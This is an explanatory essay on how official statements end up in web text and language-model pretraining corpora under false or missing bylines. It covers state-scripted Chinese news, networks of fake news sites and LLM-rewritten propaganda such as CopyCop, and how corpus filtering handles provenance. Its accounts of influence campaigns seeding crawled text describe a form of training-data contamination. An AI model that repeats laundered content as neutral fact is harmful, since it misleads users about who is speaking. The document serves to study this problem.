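# Misattributed and laundered official text in pretraining corpora

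## Official statements, bylines and the text models are trained on

An official statement is a text that an institution issues in its own name, such as a ministry's notice, a health agency's advice or a company's press release. The institution is the text's issuer, whoever drafted it. Other websites often copy official statements. Some copies name the issuer and keep the wording intact. Others omit the issuer, reword the text, or put someone else's name in the byline, the line that names a page's author. Large language models learn from collections of web pages that include both the originals and the copies.

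A model in training has only the text it is given and, unlike a person who reads strange medical advice online, can't look for the source. If a copy credits the wrong person, the model learns from the wrong credit. This follows from how training works, but it is much less clear how often it happens and how far it changes what models later tell people. Researchers have counted official wording in training data and found a good deal of it, but nobody appears to have published a count of false bylines. False bylines could be much rarer than official wording, because a site that copies a ministry's notice may well name the ministry.

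### One notice in four versions

The following example is invented, including the agency and everyone else in it. A national health agency runs a vaccination programme and posts this on its website:

> The agency advises adults over 60 to delay the second dose by eight weeks while it reviews 14 reports of fainting.

The agency's own page is version A. Three other sites copy or reword its sentence. Version B is a repost, meaning a word-for-word or nearly word-for-word copy on another site. It appears on a page of health tips under the byline of an invented doctor. Version C is a news item under the byline of an invented reporter, and it rewords the advice: "Experts advise people over 60 to wait a further eight weeks for their second dose." Version D is another repost, which keeps the agency's name at the top of the page but changes one word, turning "eight weeks" into "two weeks".

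Version B gives the correct instruction under a made-up author's name. Version D names the right institution, but its instruction would send a patient back to the clinic six weeks early. A copy's accuracy is separate from its attribution, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing the two.

### What reaches the model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. It starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. The best-known public archive of such pages is Common Crawl, run by a small nonprofit of the same name. Common Crawl says its November 2026 crawl contains 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The organisation's main crawl engineer, interviewed by Baack (2024) for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, called the idea that the archive holds the entire web "absolutely not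 true". The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, and Baack found that a growing number of publishers block it. An archive can therefore lack the original page of an official statement but hold several reposts of the statement.

Common Crawl distributes its crawls in three kinds of file, which *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) describes with examples. The first holds the raw response from each web server, including the page's HTML code. The second holds computed metadata, such as the links on the page. The third holds plain text, which Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes as the body of the page without code or images. Each record in these text files has a short header with the page's web address, the date and the length of the text, followed by the text itself. The address is therefore still available at this stage, but it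 is separate from the text, whereas a byline is part of the text if the extraction software kept it.

Developers filter this material before training on it, or use a version that someone else has filtered, such as Alphabet's C4. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The count is three years old, and even then some prominent developers, including OpenAI with GPT-4, disclosed nothing about their data. The pretraining corpus is the filtered collection plus any books, code or reference works that the developer adds.

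Software then cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, training adjusts the model to lower this quantity:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions give a lower sum. Everything to the right of the bar is earlier text, and the formula has no separate term for a publisher, an author or a date. If the fictitious doctor's name stays at the top of version B, it is among the x's, and the model learns to expect this sort of advice after that sort of name. If a filter removes the name, it has no effect. Without the agency's masthead on version A and the byline on version B, the two are the same string of tokens, and no amount of training could teach the model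 to tell them apart.

What a model can learn about a source depends on the traces left in the text. These can include a byline, a dateline (the place and date at the head of a news story, often with the name of a news agency), a web address in the body, or a phrase such as "the ministry said". Ministries have habits of style, so the wording may also hint at the source, but it is a much weaker clue to any particular issuer.

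In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) write that people adjust their understanding to the source of a text, while models process all content as equivalent samples. This describes the standard training procedure fairly but gives people a little too much credit. According to *Blurring the Source*, decades of laboratory work have shown that people often remember information but forget where they got it, though they did once know the source.

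Gao and colleagues' remedy was to put the domain name of each page, for example en.wikipedia.org, in front of the document for the first 90 percent of training. In the formula, this adds a term c for the domain to the right of the bar:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model can use c but does not have to predict it. The change was easy to make because most web corpora already include the addresses in their source metadata, which is information about where a document came from, such as its address, publisher, author and date.

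However, an address does not identify the issuer of a copied text. *Beyond URLs* (2025) notes that the domain usually corresponds to a page's format and quality, and the rest of the address to its topic. Version B has the health-tips site's domain, so a model trained with addresses would link the agency's sentence to that site.

### Four roles behind one byline

Attributing an official statement involves four questions: who drafted the words, who issued them, who published this particular copy, and who vouches for it. A byline makes these look like a single question.

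The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, similarly divided the everyday notion of a "speaker" into three roles, which different people may fill. The animator physically produces the words. The author is "someone who has selected the sentiments that are being expressed" and the wording. The principal is "someone who is committed to what the words say". Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, gives the example of a press secretary who speaks for a head of state. The press secretary is the animator, a speech writer may be the author, and the head of state is the principal. Goffman's own best example is the interpreter at a live speech, who voices words that someone else wrote for a politician and to which the politician is committed.

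Three of the four roles fit Goffman's scheme fairly well. The drafter is his author, the issuer is his principal, and whoever publishes a copy is roughly his animator. Goffman was writing about talk, but Sidnell, in *Reframing Footing*, takes up a proposal by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman to extend these ideas to all forms of human action, a much larger step than applying them to web publishing. Unlike a spoken sentence, a web copy stays up for other sites to copy, so a statement can pass through many publishers and lose something at each.

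The fourth role, vouching, has no exact counterpart in Goffman, because his principal combines two commitments that different parties can make on the web. The agency is committed to its advice, which it has to answer for and can withdraw. A newspaper that reprints the advice takes on none of that commitment, but it lends its name to the claim that the text is genuine and worth reading. A doctor named in a "medically reviewed by" line makes a similar claim explicitly. In version B, the fictitious doctor appears to have drafted the words and to vouch for them, and a hurried reader could easily think the advice is his as well.

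The distinction affects what researchers find when they look for official text in corpora. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched by publisher, looking in FineWeb, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for pages on state media outlets' web domains. If the invented agency had been on their list, they would have found only version A. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, instead searched an open Chinese-language corpus for long runs of words that also occur in state-coordinated media. This is news text that a government scripts or selects, whether or not readers know it. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a search by domain would have missed nearly all the rest.

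The figure shows where the copies appeared, so the other 88 percent did not necessarily carry false bylines. A blog that pastes in a party newspaper's article may name the newspaper in its first line, and matching the wording doesn't distinguish that blog from one that claims the article as its own.

### Why the issuer matters

When a health agency tells adults over 60 to delay a second dose, clinics start moving appointments, but the same sentence from a columnist is an opinion. Goffman says listeners hear a plain utterance as coming from someone acting in a particular social capacity, "the words taking their authority from this capacity". He adds that a person can switch capacities without changing in any other respect, which committee members call changing hats.

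In English vaccination law, whether the health secretary must act on a recommendation depends partly on which body issued it. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) is a panel of experts that advises British ministers. Under a 2009 regulation, *Obligation on the Secretary of State to ensure implementation of JCVI recommendations*, the health secretary must arrange, as far as is reasonably practicable, for some of its recommendations to take effect. Such a recommendation must come from the JCVI itself, not from one of its sub-committees. It must also concern a national vaccination programme, answer a question that the health secretary referred to the committee, and rest on an assessment that demonstrates cost-effectiveness. It cannot relate to travel or occupational health. *The United Kingdom Joint Committee on Vaccination* describes all the committee's other decisions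 as "merely advisory".

So the same experts could adopt the same sentence twice, and it would bind a minister on one occasion and no one on the other. Readers couldn't tell from the sentence which occasion it came from. A copy that reads "experts advise" has lost this information, and even one that reads "a vaccination committee recommends" has lost most of it.

Misattribution hides the issuer's interests as well as its authority. The invented agency runs the vaccination programme, so a careful reader of version A might wonder whether it wrote "reports of fainting" to play down something worse. That suspicion may be unfair, but the reader of version B has no reason to consider it, because the words seem to come from an outside doctor with no stake in the programme. CIMA's *Information Laundering and Globalized Media* describes how the issuer benefits in such cases when the text takes on the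 reputation of the organisations that pass it along.

Versions B, C and D are also hard to correct. Suppose the agency finishes its review, finds nothing wrong and drops the delay. It will update version A, but it has no control over the others, and a reader of B or C would not know whose website to check.

### Misattributed text and laundered text

Text is misattributed when a page presents it as the work or words of someone who did not write, say or issue it. Text is laundered when republishing it without attribution or under another name hides that it came from an interested issuer. An issuer is interested if it has a stake in what readers believe or do as a result. Most institutions that issue statements have such a stake, including public-spirited ones. The invented agency, for example, wants people to follow its advice and keep trusting the programme.

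| | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the words | Agency staff | Agency staff | An unknown writer, from the agency's text | Agency staff, except for one word |
| Who issued the advice | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency for "eight weeks", nobody for "two weeks" |
| Who published this copy | The agency | A health-tips site | A news site | A reposting site |
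| Who seems to vouch for it | The agency | A fictitious doctor | A fictitious reporter and unnamed "experts" | The agency |
| Misattributed? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laundered? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Version D is misattributed but not laundered. The page says the agency advised a delay of two weeks, which it never did, but anyone who doubts the claim knows where to check. Version B would be laundered but not misattributed if the doctor were removed. The agency's sentence would then appear on the health-tips site with no name attached, so the page would credit nobody falsely, but readers still couldn't tell that the agency wrote it. The same would be true of version C if a real reporter had written it. Her byline would be accurate, and "experts advise" would be vague but not quite false, since the agency presumably employs some experts.

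Version B is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Its sentence still begins "The agency advises", so readers can tell that some agency is involved. On the agency's own site, the masthead identifies it. The health-tips site doesn't name the agency, so a doctor seems to be summarising an unnamed body's advice. This hides the fact that the agency wrote the summary itself, including the mild phrase about fainting. That is enough to make version B laundered text, though it is less thoroughly laundered than version C, where "experts" replaces "the agency".

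Neither definition includes motive. The person behind version B may be a propagandist or someone filling a website with free text to sell advertising. The tokens are the same either way, and a corpus contains no record of intent.

Other writers use "laundering" more narrowly. Carrasco Rodríguez (2020), in *Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, reserves the term for a tactic of hostile actors, in which intermediaries gradually distort false or deceitful information and obscure where it came from. In her model, the information passes through placement, layering and integration, the three stages of money laundering. She excludes sharing a text unaltered, which she calls "source magnification" because it only multiplies the places where the text appears. *Blurring the Source* cites a 2012 definition by Klein that also starts from extremist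 or false narratives and describes how they move from disreputable venues into mainstream ones.

Version B would fall outside both definitions, since its medical content is accurate and nobody has distorted it. That result is sensible for an analyst tracking a hostile campaign. Carrasco Rodríguez set aside the motives of the people involved, but with only 32 cases and national experts to consult, she could trace step by step how each story had been distorted. Nobody can do this for billions of pages. Falsehood also doesn't matter much here, because a true statement from an interested party can mislead about who is speaking as easily as a false one.

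Waight and colleagues use the word "laundering" for a later step, when a model answers without naming the source. They write that the influence of state media on models "severs information and opinion from their source" and so launders government content into seemingly objective text. Version A credits the agency correctly, but a model could still repeat its advice without mentioning the agency. Copying sites and models can each remove the issuer, so a missing issuer in a model's answer does not prove that anything was wrong with the page it learned from.

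### Neighbouring practices

Plagiarism is the practice most similar to laundering. A plagiarist takes credit for someone else's work and mainly wrongs the person who did it. Issuers of press releases are rarely wronged in this way, because they want newspapers to copy them, and many would be delighted to see their sentences under a respected reporter's name. The copying harms the reader instead. A student who hands in a dead poet's lines as her own has plagiarised and misattributed them but not laundered them, because the poet has no stake in what her teacher believes.

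Licensed syndication is republication with permission, usually for a fee. The licence doesn't determine whether readers learn where the text came from, so a syndicated article can carry full credit or none.

Ghostwriting hides who drafted a text but not who issued it, because the named person stands behind it. Honest quotation names the issuer and leaves the wording unchanged. A news story that reads "the agency advised adults over 60 to delay the second dose by eight weeks" under a real reporter's byline is neither misattributed nor laundered, even though most of its words are the agency's.

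Impersonation is the reverse of laundering. Someone with no authority writes a text and puts the agency's name on it to give it the agency's authority. The text is misattributed by definition, and it can also be laundered if the impersonator is a vaccine maker passing off its own marketing as the agency's advice.

Cloaking is harder to classify. CIMA gives the example of the Russian broadcaster Russia Today, which made its affiliation less obvious by changing its name to RT. An article on RT's own site is not laundered, because it is not republished text, but a reader who has never heard of RT may know as little about its source as a reader of version B.

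Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. Laundered text may be disinformation, but it may also be entirely true, as version B is if the agency's notice was. Fact-checking will therefore not detect laundering. A checker who compared version B with the agency's advice would pass it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a local newspaper buys a story about the agency's notice from a wire service, which sells news to other outlets, and prints it under its own reporter's name. The story is misattributed because the reporter did not write it, but it is probably not laundered. The wire service has no obvious stake in when people over 60 get their second dose, and if the story still contains the words "the agency said", readers can see which party does. Whether a story is laundered can depend on the wire service. Li and colleagues' list of outlets classes China's Xinhua as state-controlled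 and South Korea's Yonhap as independent public media. A Xinhua report on Chinese policy, printed under an Ohio reporter's name, hides an issuer with a stake in the policy, while a Yonhap report on the same policy does not obviously do so. If a reporter telephones a local clinic and adds three paragraphs of her own to a wire story, her byline is partly true, and it makes sense to judge the passages separately.

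A speech that an aide drafted and a head of state reads out is neither misattributed nor laundered, because the head of state said the words and issued them. But suppose the same aide drafts an opinion article in support of the government, and a retired general agrees to put his name to it. If the general has read the article and means it, he is its principal in Goffman's sense, and it is hard to call the article misattributed. It is still laundered, because readers take it for a soldier's independent judgement and cannot see the government's part in it.

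Where the law places government text in the public domain, anyone may reprint it without credit. A site that does so breaks no rule and names no false author, but it leaves out the issuer, so the text is laundered if the issuer was interested. This seems right for the agency's notice. Calling a tide table laundered would seem absurd, because the office that computes the tides wants nothing from readers except perhaps that they stay safe. The distinction depends on the word "interested", and it is not always clear which issuers qualify. Unemployment figures, for example, look much like a tide table most of the time, but the government has a stake in how people read them when an election is near.

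Finally, a site runs version A through translation software and posts the Spanish result with no source and no byline. The text is laundered because the agency is hidden, but it isn't misattributed because no false name is given. The drafter's role is split, since agency staff decided the content and the software produced the wording. A search for copied English phrases would find nothing, because none of the original wording survives. Carrasco Rodríguez lists automated translation among the eight laundering techniques in her study and notes that the results often contain grammatical errors. Translation can also change the meaning, which is worse. If the software turned "delay by eight weeks" into the Spanish for "within eight weeks", and the site did credit the agency, the page would be misattributed but not laundered, like version D, and quite possibly the work of someone who meant to pass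 the advice on faithfully.

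## How official text comes to appear under other names

In most documented cases, somebody paid or ordered another publisher to carry the text. This is partly because the security companies and academics who document cases investigate campaigns, not blogs that carelessly copy official text without credit. Careless copying may well be more common, but there is little evidence about it. Most of the cases below come from China and Russia, because investigators have looked hardest there.

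### Scripts for Chinese newspapers

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party, which oversees the country's media, sends newspapers internal instructions to print particular texts, often articles from the state news agency Xinhua. Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, call the result "scripted propaganda" and define it as "the coerced reprinting of lightly adapted government-authored articles". The 530,694 scripted articles in their dataset make up most of the state-coordinated media that Waight and colleagues later searched for in a training corpus. The rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that openly teaches Xi Jinping's thought.

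Because the instructions are secret, the researchers had to infer which articles followed them. They looked for very similar articles that at least 10 of 46 newspapers had printed on the same day, according to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of the study by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Newspapers also share weather reports and football stories, but ten of them seldom run the same one on the same day. The clusters of articles they found matched the pattern in the more than 1,000 directives that had leaked to the website China Digital Times.

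The figure of 530,694 articles, about 5 percent of a collection of roughly 10 million from 2012 to 2022, is therefore a prediction. In the main text of their later paper, Waight and colleagues describe the articles as published "as a result of a directive from the central government", but in the supplement they more carefully write "predicted". The method could count a big Xinhua story that ten editors chose freely, or miss a script that reached only nine of the papers. The first error is probably small, because ordinary syndicated stories rarely formed such clusters.

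On 90 percent of days in the period, the vast majority of party newspapers carried at least some scripted text, and its share of their front pages rose from about 5 percent to about 20 percent. Newspapers also adapted the scripts less over time. The peak figure for major newspapers on sensitive days is 30 percent of articles in the study's abstract but more than 50 percent in the Stanford summary. For commercial newspapers, which readers might take to be independent, the summary gives two ranges, 4 to 6 percent in one place and 2 to 4 percent in another. Between 2012 and 2019, about 10 percent of the articles on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular commercial news portal, were scripted.

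The scripts covered more than ideology, and the researchers identified one about heavy rain in May 2012. Diplomacy had the highest share, at 40.6 percent of articles. Until about 20 January 2020, 708 newspapers together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the new coronavirus, and nearly all of them were scripted, so a reader who compared several newspapers' coverage in those weeks was mostly comparing copies.

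A newspaper can print a scripted article without disclosing that Xinhua or a government office wrote it, or that the government ordered the newspaper to print it. Keeping Xinhua's name on the story discloses who wrote it, but the order would hardly ever be disclosed, since the directives are internal. Introvigne, a sociologist of religion who wrote a commentary on the study for the magazine *Bitter Winter*, says that commercial newspapers ran government-written articles "frequently without proper disclosure", but he gives no figure. The clustering method can't be used to estimate one either, because it groups articles by wording and date, whatever the byline. Anywhere from a handful to a large share of the half-million articles could have false bylines.

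Chinese readers may be able to recognize articles that the state has placed in newspapers. *Seeing the State*, a 2026 conference paper, reports three online experiments in which respondents saw both these articles and ones that newspapers had written themselves. Respondents could tell the two kinds apart, first when both covered the same event and again with a wider selection. They were no more interested in one kind than the other, so they don't seem to have simply picked out the duller article.

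Chinese web editors tend to spread government text even when they receive no directive and copy whatever is easiest, because news sites may reprint only from a list of sources approved by the internet regulator. The list grew from 1,358 to 1,459 sources in 2025, according to Lingua Sinica, a publication about Chinese-language media, and most of the additions were local government platforms. The regulator also dropped *Sanlian Life Weekly*, a respected magazine that had recently investigated flooding in Beijing.

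Party newspapers also occasionally publish their own text under someone else's name. In 2025 *People's Daily* ran a commentary headlined "Basketball is a bridge that connects us" under the byline of the American player LeBron James. James had given interviews in China but, according to American press reports, did not write the article. If so, the byline was false even where the quotations were accurate, and an article written by the newspaper benefited from his popularity.

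### Public relations firms and their newspapers

The Party cannot order an editor in Vienna or Cairo to print anything, so public relations firms set up newspapers themselves.

In August 2022 Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra, analysts at the security company Mandiant, described 72 websites that posed as independent news outlets in various parts of the world (*Pro-PRC “HaiEnergy” Information Operations Campaign Leverages Infrastructure from Public Relations Firm*). The sites had names such as Austria Weekly and Egypt Daily, published in 11 languages, and often ran identical articles, including some from Chinese and Russian state media. They all used servers and domains belonging to Shanghai Haixun Technology, a public relations firm that sells "positive energy" packages. The Party uses that term for favourable messages about itself and its policies.

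At least one of these sites, inspectnews.com, appears to have invented a reporter. It published articles under the name Julian Sonntag, whose byline linked to a Facebook account called "I trust in memes". Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra do not trace Sonntag's articles to a government text. The network contained reposted state media and false bylines, but their report does not establish that any page had both.

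It is also unclear who ran the campaign. In 2022 the analysts could not say whether Haixun took part in it or even knew of it. The Record's *Pro-China influence campaign allegedly financed staged protests in Washington*, a 2023 news report, notes that Haixun's clients included Chinese police and government agencies, but that nobody had shown the state was paying for this work.

By then the campaign had reached real newspapers. Mandiant found its articles on at least 32 subdomains of legitimate American news outlets. A subdomain is an extra label at the front of a web address, such as "markets" in markets.example.com, and its owner can point it at another company's servers. These outlets had pointed theirs at servers associated with FinancialContent, an American company that supplies news sites with market data and other content. The campaign fed articles into Times Newswire, a self-described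 press-release service, and they appeared under a local newspaper's web address. Serabian said the outlets were "likely" unaware of this, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The foundation also reports that all 32 subdomains displayed the line "Data & News supplied by cloudquote.io", a FinancialContent service. The line correctly identified the company that delivered the articles, but not who had issued them.

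Citizen Lab's *PAPERWALL* (2024) describes a similar network of at least 123 sites posing as local news outlets in 30 countries. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, attributed the network to another Chinese public relations firm, Shenzhen Haimaiyunxiang Media, or Haimai. Political material was a small part of the output. The sites buried it in commercial press releases and, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, in articles from real local outlets and Chinese state media. A company's press release is also an official statement, so much of the padding was official text too. These releases were less sinister than the political material, and a release usually names the company in its text.

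*Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024), a study from the Singapore research institute RSIS, found that Haixun's sites had the same mixture of commercial press releases and identical stories from Chinese sources. It also examined four sites with Singaporean names, including todayinsg.com and lioncitylife.com, that belonged to a separate press-release network.

In November 2024 Google grouped four such firms under the name GLASSBRIDGE. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Deindexes Chinese Propaganda Network* lists them as Haixun (more than 600 sites), an unidentified company that Google calls DurinBridge (more than 200), and Haimai and Shenzhen Bowen Media (more than 100 each). The Record lists Times Newswire instead of Haimai. The firms were legally separate but shared material, and their sites republished articles from *Global Times*, a nationalist Party tabloid. According to the Alliance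 for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*, Google has blocked more than 1,000 of the sites from its search results since 2022. Blocked pages stay online unless their owners remove them, so crawlers can still save them.

Hardly anyone seems to have read these sites, though the propaganda ran for years. Serabian and Kapellmann Zafra saw little engagement from outside the campaign, and Citizen Lab's researcher called the exposure of Paperwall's sites "negligible". IRSEM (2025), the French defence ministry's research institute, calls the arrangement a "paradoxical system" and describes its "operational dysfunction".

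Graphika's *Glass Onion* offers a possible explanation. The company, which studies online networks, examined domains and subdomains that imitated major newspapers and carried advertisements, Chinese state media articles and pro-Party messages. It linked the content to 30 Chinese companies and three individuals in public relations and digital marketing, and found signs that they had used the domains to fulfil publicity contracts. Most of the domains appeared to address Chinese audiences. The firms had contracts with Party-linked bodies, but Graphika could not determine whether those bodies knew the newspapers were fake.

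That would make sense if the firm's product were a link to show the client. In that case, a local propaganda office pays for foreign coverage, the firm posts the office's text on a site that looks like a foreign newspaper, and the office can report a success to its superiors even if no foreigners read it. This interpretation goes further than Graphika's evidence, and it doesn't fit the attacks on named critics that Mandiant and Citizen Lab found, which look like ordinary propaganda. But where it holds, the issuer gains much less than it thinks and may be the one most deceived.

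### Rewriting by machine

Haixun's sites mostly copied text as it stood. A Russian network called CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, uses language models to reword it first.

DCWeekly.org, a site that posed as an American news outlet, is the clearest example of the technique. *Generative propaganda*, a peer-reviewed study, reports that the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. All its journalists were fictional. It took most of its articles from other media, either copying them whole at first and running them through AI software later, or using a mix of both methods. These plausible articles made the site look active and genuine, which let it introduce more than a dozen fabricated stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

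Recorded Future (2024), a security company that reports regularly on the CopyCop network, describes DCWeekly and new domains imitating defunct American newspapers as the network's background. CopyCop is usually said to have invented more than 1,000 journalists, and it has kept growing. In September 2025, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted at least 200 new fictional media sites since March, aimed at the United States, France and Canada, as well as sites impersonating real media brands and political parties. With 94 earlier sites aimed at Germany, the year's total was more than 300. The operators had also set up a fake fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, and had begun to use open-source language models. Malpedia, a reference database on cyber threats, names a Moscow think tank, the Center for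 Geopolitical Expertise, and Russian military intelligence as the network's backers.

CopyCop is the clearest case of false bylines on a large scale, but the network took most of its text from news outlets rather than official sources. Most of its output is therefore plagiarism, not laundering, because the original outlet usually has no interest that a false byline would conceal.

Official text reaches CopyCop's sites by two smaller routes. Some of the articles that CopyCop rewrites presumably quote ministries and agencies, and rewording can turn a minister's quoted claim into a statement by an invented reporter. CopyCop also publishes material from organisations with a stake in the subject. In June 2024 Recorded Future found two human-written articles on CopyCop's new French site, one of them a translation of a piece from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a campaigning body founded by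 the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. This is laundering in the full sense if the French page left out the foundation's name.

*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) compared articles from an AI-driven influence campaign, whose writing instructions had leaked, with a collection of ordinary news. The propaganda scored 0.11 on a measure of quotation and the ordinary news scored 0.32, a difference the researchers connect with one of the leaked instructions. News stories name their sources largely through quotations, so rewriting that removes quotations also removes much of the attribution in the body of the text. The campaign also reused its own sentences. Nearly 10 percent of its articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, versus 2.5 percent in the comparison set, so one official sentence that enters such a system can appear in many articles.

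### Aggregation by the million

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the old Soviet newspaper, republishes text from other sources without rewriting it. In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described 193 of the network's sites under the name Portal Kombat. It found no original articles on the sites, only republished posts from Russian and pro-Russian social media accounts, reports from Russian news agencies, and pages from official websites. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year.

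A larger share of this output is official text than of CopyCop's, because state news agencies and officials are among its direct sources, but less of it may be laundered. If a page reproduces a Russian official's post and credits the official, Carrasco Rodríguez's term "source magnification" would describe it better than "laundering". The page gives the Russian state another copy of its text, perhaps at a local-looking web address. Pages that omit the credit do launder the text, and with millions of pages a year, even a small proportion would be a lot of text.

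### Ordinary commerce

State media can get articles onto real American news sites by paying a distribution service. Szadziewski, Irwin and Carrdus (2024), in *Faithfully Implementing Propaganda*, found a *Global Times* article about Xi Jinping's visit to Xinjiang on the website of KLAS-TV, a Las Vegas television station. Stations in Washington, Sacramento, Columbus and Austin also carried the newspaper's content. All of these stations belong to Nexstar, which owns 200 stations and has an agreement to take material from PR Newswire, a company that distributes text for a fee and had *Global Times* as a customer. The writers work for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group with strong views on the subject, but the route they describe is easy to follow.

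Everyone in this chain did ordinary business, and no one invented a reporter. *Global Times* got its article onto local news sites, PR Newswire got its fee, and Nexstar got free or cheap material for its pages. But according to Szadziewski and colleagues, the station sites published the text "with no mention of its source". A viewer in Las Vegas has more reason to trust KLAS-TV than a Parisian has to trust an unfamiliar newspaper, so this method probably lends an issuer someone else's reputation more effectively than anything Haixun built.

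The same writers also object to "China Watch", a series of inserts that the state-owned *China Daily* pays newspapers and magazines to carry. According to its filings under American law on foreign agents, *China Daily* spends hundreds of thousands of dollars a year placing its content in major print media. *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Telegraph* have stopped running the inserts. Readers of an insert titled "China Watch" can at least look up that name, whereas the article on the KLAS-TV site gave them no name to look up.

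Opinion articles take more work to disguise, because newspapers expect their authors to have some standing. In September 2023 the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported that news outlets in Bangladesh and abroad had published hundreds of opinion articles praising Bangladesh's government under the names of experts who appeared not to exist. Those bylines are false whoever wrote the articles, but the articles are laundered official text only if the government, or somebody working for it, supplied the words. Praise for a government is weak evidence of that, because sincere admirers and volunteers hoping for a favour also write it.

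Official text also appears on sites with no visible reason to carry it. Waight and colleagues listed the ten domains with the most matches to Chinese state-coordinated media. Most belonged to state or Party bodies, but the list also included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The Publicity Department seems unlikely to have chosen any of these three as a mouthpiece. Their owners may have wanted free text to attract visitors from search engines, but this is a guess.

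Professional newsrooms also reuse text constantly. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compared articles from the Slovenian Press Agency (STA) with the foreign agency reports it had received. Software found 8,432 pairs of matching sentences. The researchers removed more than half of them because STA had published its article before the foreign one arrived. Of the 4,004 pairs left, only 4.4 percent were simple one-to-one matches. In the rest, journalists had paraphrased, merged or split sentences. Most of the reuse was in the middle of articles, and the opening of a foreign report reappeared in the opening of an STA article in only 31 cases.

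These are normal habits of agency journalism, and STA's journalists had no reason to hide anything, but the result resembles deliberately laundered text. The wording and sentence order have changed, and the opening, where an agency's name usually appears, is new.

### Concealment and carelessness

A public relations firm working for a client may remove the source from a *Global Times* article, and a retired teacher who liked the article may paste it into her blog without thinking to credit it. As with version B of the invented notice, readers can't tell the motive from the text alone.

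Investigators who established intent in the cases above relied on evidence from outside the articles. They used leaked directives for the scripted newspapers and contracts for Glass Onion. For HaiEnergy, the evidence included a spreadsheet on one of Haixun's own websites that listed some of the fake outlets, apparently for distributing content. A crawl of the finished articles would either lack this evidence or contain it on a separate page with nothing to connect it to the articles.

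Even with such evidence, whether a page was deliberately misattributed can have different answers for the different parties that handled it. An article on a real newspaper's subdomain passed through a campaign that wanted to disguise it, a press-release service whose role is disputed, a data supplier that distributes whatever it receives, and a newspaper whose staff probably never saw it. Only the campaign clearly meant to deceive. On Glass Onion's sites, the intermediary firm did the deceiving, while the Party-linked client may have thought it was buying honest publicity.

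The difference matters most when somebody tries to correct the attribution. The teacher will probably add a credit if a reader asks, and Nexstar could start labeling *Global Times* articles at any time. The operators of a network that depends on concealment have good reason to move to new sites instead. After Google spent two years blocking Haixun's sites and others like them, the four firms still had hundreds of domains between them. CopyCop set up more than 300 new sites in 2025, over a year after the BBC and Clemson University exposed DCWeekly.

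## What corpus building does to copies and bylines

FineWeb is one of the easiest large corpora to follow from crawl to finished text, because its builders published their code and tested most of their choices. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how they turned 96 of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots of the web into 15 trillion tokens of English text. A sister corpus, FineWeb2, covers more than 1,000 other languages. The largest AI companies may handle bylines differently, and lawsuits have revealed some details of OpenAI's methods.

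Suppose Common Crawl finds all four versions of the invented agency's notice. FineWeb's software would block adult sites by their web addresses, extract the text from the remaining pages, discard pages that aren't in English or look like junk, remove duplicates, and then filter again. Nobody designed these steps to either hide or preserve a text's origin.

### Which sites let the crawler in

Website owners can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in robots.txt, a small file on the site. Crawlers can ignore the request, but the main ones, including Common Crawl's, seem to obey it. In December 2025 the American judge Sidney Stein ruled that a robots.txt file does not control access to a site and compared it to a "keep off the grass" sign, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025).

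Reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among those with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable sites completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23 percent in September 2023.

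Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar gap. Among news outlets, 55.4 percent of those rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. Both teams took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the second result is not a fully independent check on the first. Popular sites are also more likely to block OpenAI's crawler. About a quarter of the thousand most visited sites do, compared with about a tenth of the top million. The health-tips site that carries version B would probably rank far down that list.

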